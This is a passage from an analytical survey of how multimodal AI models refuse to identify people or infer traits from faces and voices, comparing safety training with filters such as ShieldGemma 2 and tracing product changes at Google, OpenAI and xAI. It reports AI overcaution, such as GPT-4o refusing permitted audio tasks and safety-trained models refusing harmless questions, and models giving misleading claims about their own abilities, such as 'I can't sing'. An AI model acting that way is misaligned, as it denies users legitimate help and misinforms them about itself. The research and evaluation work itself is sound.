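One open model, InternVL2.5-78B, also refused to recognise people. Kim and colleagues noticed that it was the only member of its family with a public web chatbot, and suggested that extra safety filters might be responsible. Those filters could explain the refusals only if the researchers' questions went through the chatbot. If they ran the downloaded model on their own machines, as researchers normally do with open weights, the chatbot's filters could not have affected it, and the refusals would have come from training.

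The paper also quotes GPT-4o's explanation of its refusals, which mentions hard-coded behaviour, human feedback and filters that suppress names. This isn't evidence of how the refusals work, because a language model can't inspect its training or the software around it. It generates the explanation as plausible text, like anything else it writes. GPT-4o also lists Gemini among the models trained to avoid identifying people, but Gemini hardly ever refused in this benchmark. Kim and colleagues cite the explanation to support their view that the models treat identity as a privacy matter, but their refusal counts support it better.

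### What voice models infer about a speaker

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, tested the October 2024 API version of GPT-4o on 180 audio tasks without trying to get around its refusals. The model declined nearly all requests to classify a speaker's age or gender, as OpenAI intended.

GPT-4o's refusals were inconsistent on other tasks. It tended to refuse one task that involved judging whether two recordings came from the same speaker, but answered another that was essentially the same. It often declined to count the speakers in a recording, name the genre of a piece of music or tell whether a recording was fake. OpenAI's published rules give no reason to refuse any of these. Lin and colleagues could see only the model's replies, so they had to guess at the cause. They suspect that the wording of the instructions or the quality of the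 audio led to the refusals, or that OpenAI had trained the model to decline tasks it was likely to get wrong.

He, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Model Hears You* that GPT-4o could often name well-known speakers by voice when it failed to refuse. Post-training had therefore probably taught it to withhold some names it could have given, as with GPT-4V and faces.

He and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could stop GPT-4o from judging emotions at work, which EU law prohibits in most cases. They used 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. The system prompt told the model to refuse if the setting was a workplace, and the user pressed it to answer anyway. GPT-4o refused for only 43.1% of the clips. When it received a transcript instead of the sound, it refused every time, which suggests the instruction was clear enough to follow.

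GPT-4o's answers were also not especially accurate. It recognised 84.6% of the happy clips it responded to but only 48.3% of the angry ones.

A voice can also affect the answer to a question that isn't about the voice. The same researchers had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. For a make-up salesperson, the figures were 45% and 26%. With so few voices, the gap for construction workers is only borderline significant, and some variations of the test showed less bias or none. Still, measuring refusal rates would not detect this kind of problem, because the model answers the question.

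A system that transcribed the speech first would have given the language model the same words for all 43 voices. He and colleagues therefore recommend giving a model access to the audio only when the task requires it. This protection comes from the product's design, so it does not depend on the model behaving well.

### Eight traits in 22,000 recordings

The largest of these voice studies is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*. They played 22,064 clips to 13 models and asked about eight traits of the speakers. Most of the clips came from public lectures, and the researchers checked the speakers' details against biographies and public records. The table shows how often three commercial models refused and how often they were right, with refusals counted as wrong:

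| Trait | GPT-4o Audio: refused / right | Gemini 2.5 Flash: refused / right | Gemini 2.5 Pro: refused / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% / 4% | 2% / 94% | 1% / 94% |
| Age | 26% / 3% | 8% / 16% | 0% / 39% |
| Accent | 54% / 6% | 16% / 40% | 1% / 54% |
| Weight | 100% / 0% | 44% / 3% | 1% / 39% |
| Health | 20% / 35% | 13% / 39% | 1% / 45% |
| Education | 65% / 21% | 21% / 6% | 29% / 9% |
| Income | 94% / 0% | 61% / 7% | 46% / 35% |
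| Social class | 49% / 15% | 16% / 28% | 5% / 47% |

GPT-4o Audio was by far the most cautious model, and probably more cautious than its refusal rates indicate. It refused 63% of the questions about gender and answered only 4% correctly. Guessing on the remaining 37% would have produced far more correct answers, so many of those replies must have avoided the question in some other way.

GPT-4o Audio was sometimes more cautious than OpenAI's own rules required. It refused more than half of the questions about accents, though the rules allowed it to answer them with a hedge.

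Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost every question about gender, age, accent, weight and health. These results give little sign of any unpublished Google rules against such inferences, but Gemini answered questions about income and education less often. *AudioTrust* (2025) likewise found that most of the audio models it covered seldom declined to infer a speaker's age or ethnicity.

Wang and colleagues also tried a safety instruction on six of the other models. On average, refusals rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender. An instruction evidently works much better for traits that a model already treats as private.

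Traits can identify a person even if the model never gives a name. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) used specialised classifiers to infer several traits from each speaker's recordings. The inferred combination was unique for 31.9% of the speakers in the test set, compared with 38.9% for their true traits, so the classifiers' mistakes lowered the share by only seven percentage points. Far more people would share each combination in a whole city, so the risk is greater when the listener already knows that the speaker is one of a few dozen colleagues.

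### Refusals in speech and in text

Outside results support OpenAI's finding that refusals mostly carry over from text to speech, at least for requests whose words are themselves harmful. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that refusal rates for openly harmful requests stayed high when researchers switched from text to audio, and rose for Gemini models. *AHELM* (2025) found that, on a set of hostile spoken requests, GPT-4o's audio models refused about as often as systems that transcribed the speech first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only about half of the requests.

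The transfer is much weaker when the danger is in the sound. *VoxSafeBench* includes requests whose words are harmless but whose recording contains a warning sign, such as another person talking in the background. A reference model responded safely almost every time when the researchers wrote the sign into a transcript, but models that had to hear it gave clearly less safe responses for every type of sign.

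Detecting background speech more often may not be enough to solve this. GPT-4o Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but scored only 8.3% on the benchmark's measure of acting on it. Gemini 3 Pro detected it in 91.5% of cases and scored 94.3%. OpenAI's 2024 transfer test could not have revealed this weakness because it used clean synthetic speech.

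## Experiments that compare safety training with filters

Researchers can measure the effect of a single safety fix on a model whose weights are public, which outsiders can't do with GPT, Gemini or Claude. They count how often the unmodified model answers harmful requests, then add the fix and send the same requests again, so any change must come from the fix. They also send harmless requests before and after the fix to measure over-refusal.

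Many of the image experiments use LLaVA, an open model that connects an image encoder to an existing language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words. Google's Gemini Team found that refusals learned from text did not also work for pictures, though they might have, since pictures and words end up in the same form. The team published no figures.

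### Text-only training and pictures

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) first compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model it is built on, using text alone. Vicuna answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, and LLaVA answered 26.5%. Learning to handle pictures had weakened Vicuna's refusals. The researchers found 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data, but when they removed these and retrained the model, it still answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions.

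They then built VLGuard, a training set of 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless pictures. GPT-4 with vision wrote about 3,000 instructions and answers to go with them. Each harmless picture had one acceptable instruction and one harmful one, so the model could not learn the right response from the picture alone. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on this set and, separately, on an existing text-only safety set, adding the same 5,000 ordinary examples each time. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

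| Safety training added | Text only | Harmful instruction, harmless picture | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| Text-only set | 0% | 85.1% | 56.6% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Training on the text-only set made answers to text requests safe but did little for requests with pictures, even when the harmful part was in the words. Training on VLGuard nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the test was easier because its pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures.

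A few months later, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs. Their method minimises

−0.5 *H* + *R* + *K*

where *H* is the model's error in reproducing a harmful answer, *R* its error in giving a refusal instead, and *K* how far its answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original model's. The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at harmful answers.

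Unlearning with text alone cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of prompts with pictures, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Unlearning with pictures cut them only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and took 14.7 hours instead of 2.2. But the picture data was a small set containing only images of written text. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of pictures cut the rates to 7.9% and 6.8%. The variety of the examples probably mattered more than whether they included pictures.

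### Test questions that give the picture away

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, had a judge model rate the requests in four common image safety tests, once with the picture and once without. Nearly every request it rated harmful with the picture was also rated harmful without it. A model could pass such a test without using the picture, so good results after text-only training are weak evidence of image safety.

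This doesn't explain everything, because VLGuard also has harmful written instructions, and text-only training barely reduced how often models answered them. The choice of text examples, or the way each group trained and scored its models, must have mattered too.

Hu and colleagues wrote 2,241 new requests in which the question is harmless by itself. One shows drugs and syringes, and the user asks about getting fast results with "this equipment". GPT-4o graded the answers, counting a refusal or a suitable warning as safe:

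| Model | Safe answers before | After text-only training | After training with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Text-only training carries over to pictures to some extent, but how far depends heavily on the model. For Qwen2-VL, a newer open model from Alibaba, it produced 83% of the improvement that training with pictures did. For the larger LLaVA, it produced only 31%. Qwen2-VL may recognise more of what is in a picture, which would let it apply the refusals it learned from text.

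The researchers also repeated textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The resulting model passed the older safety tests but scored zero on two tests of general ability, where it kept repeating itself. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, had found almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. Training a model to get worse at something has no natural stopping point, so the outcome may depend on small differences in the settings.

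Two fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged gave very different results on the same material. A written safety instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5% in a sample of 500 requests. The best training method reached 35.5%. All the requests were harmful, so the test could not show whether the instruction also caused needless refusals. The other fix was to filter the pictures, but two widely used detectors of explicit images flagged none of them. Such detectors look mainly for sexual content. One built to recognise drugs or weapons would have caught more, but many of the pictures are harmful only in combination with the question.

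Hu and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written captions, so that the models' text refusals could apply to them. They concluded that captions make models safer, but their figures are mixed. In a sample of 200 requests, the share of safe answers rose from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL and fell from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B reliably refused harmful text but often answered risky combinations of text and pictures. The researchers recorded how the models' internal activity changed when they refused text, then added that change while the models processed the combinations they had failed to refuse. The models' tendency to refuse rose substantially, with a smaller increase for harmless requests. Evidently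 the models could already refuse harmful requests, but the pictures had not triggered a refusal. This fix leaves the weights unchanged, but unlike an ordinary filter it needs access to the model's internal activity.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a stricter method to keep the text of a prompt from revealing what the picture shows. Every picture, harmful or not, comes with the same neutral request for the steps of the activity it shows, so any difference in the response must come from the picture.

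### Harmless questions refused after training

Zong and colleagues found that training on VLGuard could make a model too cautious. LLaVA answered 91.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest before this training, 41.6% after training without the 5,000 ordinary examples, and 80.8% after training with them.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found a much larger problem when they tried harmless questions from SPA-VL, a different image safety set. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

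| Version | Harmful answered, VLGuard | Harmful answered, SPA-VL | Harmless refused, VLGuard | Harmless refused, SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 46.4% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| VLGuard mixed into its training | 0.2% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 68.7% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% | 17.7% | 1.3% | 18.1% |

The trained model had an over-refusal rate of 4.5% on VLGuard but refused more than two thirds of the harmless questions on SPA-VL, so a developer who tested it only on VLGuard would have missed the problem.

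Chen and colleagues traced this partly to the wording of the training questions. In VLGuard, the word "share" appeared only in harmful requests. When they reworded harmless VLGuard questions to begin with "Share", the trained model refused 91.8% of them because it had learned to react to a word unrelated to danger. Zong and colleagues were unlikely to notice this because their test questions had the same wording patterns as their training questions.

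The unlearning method in the table trains the model to turn harmful requests into meaningless internal signals, without showing it example refusals to imitate. It avoids most of the over-refusal but lowers ordinary accuracy by about one or two percentage points. However, the model refused only 4.8% of the harmful VLGuard requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%, so a user who asks about something dangerous would usually get no warning or explanation.

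In this study, removing harmful examples from LLaVA's training data did not reduce how often it answered harmful requests. The retrained model answered 65.7% of those in VLGuard, slightly more than the original.

### Training voice models to refuse

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's text refusals mostly carried over to speech. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured harmful answers from three open Qwen models before and after safety training with audio. They tested text alone, speech alone, and a spoken question with a written prompt asking the model to answer it.

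| Model | Text alone | Speech alone | Speech with written prompt | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.5% → 0.5% | – | 56.7% → 7.5% | 1.1% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% → 2.8% | 6.2% → 2.4% | 28.1% → 5.9% | 1.3% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.1% → 2.7% | 8.6% → 1.7% | 10.0% → 2.1% | 1.7% → 2.2% |

Before the training, speech alone produced fewer harmful answers than text alone, which fits OpenAI's finding. Combining speech and writing produced many more harmful answers in the two older models, which a test comparing only text with speech would not have shown.

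For the training set, Yang and colleagues turned 700 harmful questions into speech and gave each a harmless twin that differed by one to three words. A question about teaching a dog to kill cats, for example, became one about teaching it to befriend them. Their method works on *V*, the list of numbers from which the model chooses the first word of its answer:

1. They measure how *V* changes when an instruction tells the model to refuse, compared with its value for the harmless twin. The average change, reduced to the parts that favour a refusal, is *D*.
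2. They train the model to produce *V* + *D* for harmful questions and *V* − *D* for harmless ones.
3. They penalise large changes to the weights, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

The harmless twins helped even with a simpler training method. With that method, Qwen2-Audio refused 10.1% of harmless questions when the training set contained twins, and 16.6% when it contained unrelated harmless questions.

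Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,400 spoken questions with complete answers had a worse side effect. Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers fell from 28.1% to 19.7% for speech with a written prompt, but rose from 10.9% to 36.1% for text alone and from 6.2% to 19.8% for speech alone. A developer who adds safety training for one kind of input therefore has to test the others again.

Whether a model is less safe with speech or text seems to depend on the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) sent the same prompts in both forms and found that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text, though the differences were small.

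All the training speech in Yang and colleagues' experiment was synthetic, and the questions were plain. The low over-refusal rates also call for caution. According to *AOR-Bench* (2026), researchers had been measuring over-refusal in audio models with text questions converted to speech, but a speaker's emotion, gender or pace may also affect whether a model refuses.

### How ShieldGemma 2 checks a picture

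A picture filter can itself be a language model. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model that accepts images. The filter receives a picture and a written policy, such as a ban on "excessive blood and gore", and must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the picture breaks the policy.

Google built it in four steps:

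1. It generated about 10,000 pictures for each of three policies, on sexual, dangerous and violent content, varying the subject, setting and style.
2. It added 120,000 real pictures from the web, chosen because a text filter had found their captions suspicious, and further generated pictures designed to be hard to classify.
3. Gemini 2 Flash labelled the pictures according to the written policies, which saved most of the work of human labelling.
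4. Google trained Gemma 3 on the labels. For half the examples the model learned to give only the verdict, and for the other half to add a short reason.

The filter turns its answer into a score. If *a* and *b* are the log-likelihoods of "Yes" and "No", the score is

(exp(*a*/*T*) + *c*) / (exp(*a*/*T*) + exp(*b*/*T*) + 2*c*)

where *T* and *c* adjust how confident the scores are. With *T* = 1 and *c* = 0, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3 produces a score of 0.67. Whoever runs the filter decides how high the score must be to block a picture.

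Google tested it on about 500 generated pictures per policy. Since it published the share of pictures that broke each policy, one can work out how many acceptable pictures the filter flagged:

| Policy | Precision | Recall | Acceptable pictures flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 87.6% | 89.7% | 8% |
| Dangerous content | 95.6% | 91.9% | 9% |
| Violence and gore | 80.3% | 90.4% | 10% |

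The filter's precision is by far the highest on dangerous content because two thirds of the test pictures for that policy broke the rule. It flags acceptable pictures about as often under that policy as under the others. Everyday pictures are presumably easier to classify than the test pictures, so the filter would flag fewer of them.

For sexual content, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.6% on Google's own set but 64.2% on an outside set of 603 pictures that Google relabelled to match its policies. The filter wrongly flagged 11.3% of acceptable pictures as dangerous and 4.1% as violent.

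ShieldGemma 2 does not receive the user's question, so it should answer "No" to a photograph of a bicycle lock whether the user has lost the key or wants to steal the bicycle. Google also says the filter is not designed for conversations or for harmless images made harmful by added text. Users can write their own policies, such as ones on hate symbols or recognisable faces, but Google tuned the filter only for its own three policies.

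A filter that checks one picture at a time misses harm that arises from several pictures together. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a camera and a bedroom, which together can suggest secret filming. The researchers made 4,000 training examples to teach the main model to recognise such combinations.

Newer filters receive more of the conversation. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) judges the picture, the whole request and the answer separately, and it uses the picture and request when judging the answer, so it could in principle flag the bicycle thief example.

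Two papers also tested whether filters work on media they were not trained on. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), filters trained only on text outperformed competing models on six of seven safety measures for text and pictures. *OmniGuard* (2025) uses one filter for text, images, video and audio. The filter generally worked on a medium left out of its training, but leaving out text made it worse at judging spoken versions of written prompts.

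### Cost, delay and replacing the model

None of these experiments compares a filter with trained refusals on the same model with the same harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI's counts for Images 2.0 come closer but leave out refusals of harmless requests. The figures below come from different tests, so they show the kind of drawback involved but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Fix | Safety examples | Training | Extra work per request | Harmless material refused or flagged |
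|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, on LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2,000 pictures | Under 1 hour on two A100 chips | None | 8.8% → 19.2% of XSTest questions |
| Speech training, on Qwen models | 1,400 questions | About 35 minutes on two A100 chips | None | 0.9 points more on average |
| ShieldGemma 2 | More than 120,000 pictures | 4,000 steps on Google's own chips | One check per policy | 8% to 10% of test pictures (calculated) |

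Computing time was a minor cost of the trained fixes. Zong and colleagues stopped at 2,000 pictures because using GPT-4 with vision to write the examples was expensive. A company would also have to pay for broader tests, since the over-refusal on SPA-VL did not show up on VLGuard.

Unlike a trained refusal, a filter adds a separate step that must process every picture. Google's published results for ShieldGemma 2 cover accuracy but not speed, though the model's size allows a rough estimate of the added computation. For the same amount of input, a filter with 4 billion parameters needs about half as much computation as a main model with 8 billion. The added computation would be small relative to that of a very large model. Google recommends storing the shared part of the computation when checking one picture against several policies. The filter can run while the main model prepares its answer,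 but to block reliably, the product must wait for the filter's result before showing anything.

The filter has a clear advantage when a developer replaces the main model. ShieldGemma 2 classifies the picture, so it works the same way in front of any model. A developer who relies on trained refusals has to repeat the training, and the old examples may work less well on the new model. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), VLGuard training left LLaVA as helpful as before but made InternVL2-8B overcautious and noticeably less helpful. The researchers attribute LLaVA's better result to ordinary examples that matched its original training data. Yang and colleagues had to choose a different setting for Qwen2-Audio than for the other two Qwen models to keep over-refusal low.

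The rules are also easier to change with a filter that reads a written policy. The developer can edit the policy and test the result the same day, although the filter's accuracy on a new subject is uncertain. A safety-trained model would usually need new examples and another round of training.

### How far the results apply to GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

The effects found in the open-model experiments probably run in the same direction in the commercial models. The experiments agree with the Gemini Team's finding that text-only examples were not enough, and with OpenAI's decision to train GPT-4V on prompts with pictures in place of words. The size of the effects transfers much less well. LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are open models of about the same size, but after text-only training, one gave safe answers in 14% of cases and the other in 67%.

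LLaVA is an especially poor substitute for a commercial model in a before-and-after test of a fix. Its makers attached vision to a finished language model, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini are natively multimodal. It also began these experiments with very little protection against harmful pictures. Reducing harmful answers from 73% to almost zero is easier than improving a model whose developer has already fixed the obvious failures.

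*MSTS* (2025) compared MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, with GPT-4o on 400 requests with pictures and equivalent requests in text. MiniCPM gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the requests with pictures and 2.5% of those in text. GPT-4o was equally safe in both forms, with 1.0% unsafe answers in text, so on this test it lacked the gap that the open-model studies try to close. MiniCPM was also safe by accident in 9.0% of the picture requests, compared with 2.3% in text, so its poor understanding of pictures made it look safer than it was.

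On the harder VLSBench requests, GPT-4o shared the weakness of the open models. It refused or gave a warning in only 21.4% of cases, compared with 26.3% for Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and 49.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are commercial models from 2024, and any filters around them may have contributed to their scores.

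## What developers changed, withdrew or relaxed after launch

Outsiders can't switch off the filters around GPT, Gemini or Claude, but developers make a similar change when they withdraw a feature or relax a rule after launch. The time this takes is a clue to whether the safeguard is in the model's training or in the system around it, because developers can quickly edit instructions, filter settings and menus, while new safety training often arrives with the next model.

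The speed of a change is only weak evidence of how the developer made it. Training can be quick. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard in less than an hour. A developer can also change the model without new training by going back to an older set of weights. A long wait may be due to legal review, extra testing or the launch schedule. A fast restriction shows only where the company stepped in, which may not be where the fault was.

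| Date | Change | Trigger | Layer changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google stops Gemini from making pictures of people | Historical figures with the wrong race | Product restriction | About three weeks after launch |
| May 2024 | OpenAI withdraws the voice Sky | Scarlett Johansson's objection | Product restriction | Four days after talks began |
| August 2024 | Google announces the return of pictures of people | Improved image model and tests | New model, with limits | About six months after the pause |
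| September 2024 | OpenAI releases Advanced Voice Mode widely, without singing | Creators' rights | Filters, probably with an instruction or training | Four months after a demo with singing |
| March 2025 | OpenAI allows pictures of adult public figures | Uses in education and satire | Not stated | More than a year after DALL·E 3 |
| January 2026 | X restricts Grok's pictures of real people | Backlash over sexualised pictures | Access limits and unspecified measures | About a week after a first limit |
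| By October 2026 | OpenAI lets API customers create voices | Not stated | Access terms and checks | About two years after the GPT-4o card |

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to the Gemini app in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew historical figures with the wrong race, and critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature.

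Google explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). It said it had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. It also wanted users who asked for football players, or someone walking a dog, to see a range of people, but said that users who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly what they asked for.

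Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. The tuning didn't account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google had intended and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

His account doesn't establish which part of the system was at fault. "Tuning" could mean post-training or instructions that the app added to a request before passing it on. Google had built the feature on Imagen 2, an image model separate from Gemini, so the app could have added instructions before a request reached Imagen 2. His account also doesn't explain why the feature grew more cautious over time. Use alone doesn't change a model's weights, so Google must have been updating either the model or something around it.

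Google paused the generation of pictures of people and left other pictures available. It did this far too quickly to have retrained an image model from scratch. Like Bard's deletion of uploaded photographs, the pause was a product restriction that needed some way of detecting people. It stopped the historical errors but also blocked every harmless request for a picture of a person.

Google announced the return of the feature on 28 August (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It came with a new image model, Imagen 3, and started with paying users writing in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors.

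The feature may have taken six months to return because fixing the fault required a better model. The wait could also reflect the extensive testing Raghavan had promised, or Google may have been waiting for a model it was already developing. Google gave no error rate in either post, so readers couldn't check how much the accuracy had improved. OpenAI published one for GPT-4o the following year.

### Sky and the limits of an approved voice

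OpenAI launched Sky and four other ChatGPT voices on 25 September 2023, when the voice feature still chained separate programs together. OpenAI used Sky again on 13 May 2024 to demonstrate GPT-4o. Many listeners thought the voice sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*.

Johansson also thought OpenAI's Sky voice sounded like hers. In a statement covered in Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024), she said she had turned down Sam Altman's offer the previous September to voice ChatGPT. Altman contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI went ahead before they could talk. After the demonstration, Altman posted "her". Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at the resemblance, and that OpenAI paused Sky after her lawyers demanded that it explain exactly how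 it had made the voice.

OpenAI denied that Sky was an imitation. In OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), it said the voice belonged to another professional actress, whom it would not name, speaking naturally. It also published a timeline:

- **May 2023:** a casting call brings in more than 400 submissions, and the casting team draws up a first list of 14 actors.
- **June and July 2023:** the five chosen actors record their voices.
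- **11 September 2023:** Altman talks to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declines a week later.
- **10 May 2024:** Altman asks whether she might reconsider. By OpenAI's dates, this was three days before the demonstration.
- **15 May 2024:** OpenAI begins discussing Sky with her team.
- **19 May 2024:** OpenAI pauses Sky.

If the timeline is right, OpenAI did not hire the voice actress as a replacement after Johansson refused. The timeline doesn't show why the selectors liked her voice, or whether any of them noticed a resemblance to Johansson's. OpenAI's casting criteria included qualities such as warmth and charisma, which would fit many actors. Altman apologised to Johansson for not communicating better and maintained that OpenAI had never meant the voice to resemble hers.

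OpenAI needed only four days from the start of the talks because it was removing a menu option. The "pause" has lasted more than two years. OpenAI's October 2026 help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, still lists the other four original voices but not Sky. Withdrawing an option doesn't remove recordings from training data, though. OpenAI said its voice actors had also contributed to GPT-4o's new voice features, but didn't say whether it kept Sky's recordings out of later training.

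GPT-4o's voice filter, which OpenAI described three months later, could not have prevented this dispute, because Johansson's complaint was about Sky, an approved preset voice. The filter checks whether the model is speaking in the chosen preset voice, so if a user had chosen Sky, it would have let speech in that voice through.

According to Willison's reading of the GPT-4o card, quoted by Futurism, users would not be able to trick the model into using "an unapproved voice". How well that protects people depends on which voices OpenAI approves. To detect whether a voice resembles someone else's, OpenAI would need recordings of everyone who might object and a rule for how alike two voices may be. Even then, a match would not prove copying, since two people can naturally sound alike.

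### What became of the singing ban

GPT-4o sang in the May 2024 demonstration, but the released voice mode refused to. In Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, it answered a request for a lullaby with "I can't sing or hum" and a request for opera with "I can't produce music." These replies were misleading about the model's abilities in the same way as Claude's claim to be face blind.

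During the limited alpha, OpenAI instructed its voice assistant not to sing and used filters to block music. It kept the ban when it began the wider release on 24 September 2024. *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users* (The Star, 2024) reported new filters to block some requests for music and other copyrighted audio. Tarantola quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had taken several measures "to respect creators' rights", which covered "musical content including singing".

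The spoken refusals suggest that the filters did not work alone. A filter can cut off music without making the model say that it can't hum, so an instruction or further training probably produced that answer, with the filter there to stop any singing that started anyway. The ban also covered much more than copyrighted music. A music detector can't distinguish a current hit from a centuries-old lullaby or a tune the user has just made up, so OpenAI blocked them all.

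It is unclear whether the singing ban still applies. OpenAI does not mention singing in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the GPT-Live system card or its October 2026 help page. It may have lifted the ban without announcing it, or a filter may still be running.

### From preset voices to voices made to order

OpenAI changed its rule on preset voices more openly. ChatGPT itself still offers only voices that OpenAI has chosen. The company says GPT-Live has safeguards against imitating a real person, but doesn't say whether these are filters or training. Supported GPT-Live audio has also carried a SynthID watermark since 31 July 2026.

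API customers have more freedom. In its guide to custom voices, OpenAI describes two ways to make one:

| | From a recording | From a written description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Eligible customers, through the sales team | All API customers |
| Main check | The speaker reads a set consent sentence, and the voice must match the sample | None that involves a real speaker |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |
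| Main rule on imitation | The speaker must agree to the copy | No imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character |

For recordings, OpenAI has moved its main check from when the model speaks to when the voice is created. The service rejects a sample if the speaker does not match the person who gave consent. This makes it harder to upload a clip of a stranger, the misuse OpenAI feared with GPT-4o. But the check would not have settled the Sky dispute either, because the actress who voiced Sky could have read the consent sentence truthfully and Johansson would still have objected.

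Impersonation is harder to catch when a customer creates a voice from a written description, because there is no recording to compare with the result. A customer could describe a celebrity's accent, pitch and raspiness without giving a name. OpenAI forbids impersonation but describes no check for it in this part of the guide. OpenAI also warns that two customers may end up with similar voices.

### Describing, naming and depicting real people

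OpenAI loosened its rules on real people at different times, starting with descriptions of them. It had switched these off in the Be My Eyes pilot, but by September 2023 it was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone.

Rules on pictures of real people changed the most. OpenAI tried to block all public figures in DALL·E, then allowed adult public figures when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The new rule did not necessarily require new training. OpenAI could have dropped a list of blocked names without changing the generator, and a launch is a convenient time to rewrite a policy.

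By October 2026 OpenAI was inviting users to make pictures of themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a "Try on" button lets shoppers upload a selfie and see themselves in a piece of clothing. ChatGPT keeps the photo for later use unless the user deletes it. OpenAI doesn't explain in the notes how it checks that the photo shows the user, although its image filters presumably still apply.

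There is much less evidence that developers changed how they handle naming people. In April 2025 OpenAI still counted a refusal as the right answer when someone asked o3 to identify a person in a photograph. OpenAI stopped reporting this in its later image tests, so a gradual relaxation would be hard to see from outside. In October 2026 it began letting paying ChatGPT users upload recordings of meetings and interviews, which gives them a new way to ask who is speaking. Its announcement does not cover such questions.

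The rules should also appear in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI said the revised version it published in February 2025 was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi, lists privacy and creators' rights among the Spec's platform-level rules. Those headings are too broad to determine whether a model may name a senator in a photograph.

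OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Even a precise rule in it would only state how OpenAI wants its models to behave. New wording doesn't change a model until OpenAI trains on it or turns it into an instruction or a filter, so the date of a revision is poor evidence of when the behaviour changed.

### Grok's pictures of real people

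xAI, Musk's AI company, had published far less about this risk before it had to act. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes training on examples of refusals, a fixed safety prompt and input filters. The main refusal test covers twelve kinds of serious crime, including the creation of child sexual abuse material. The model answered almost none of the requests, even when testers used jailbreaks.

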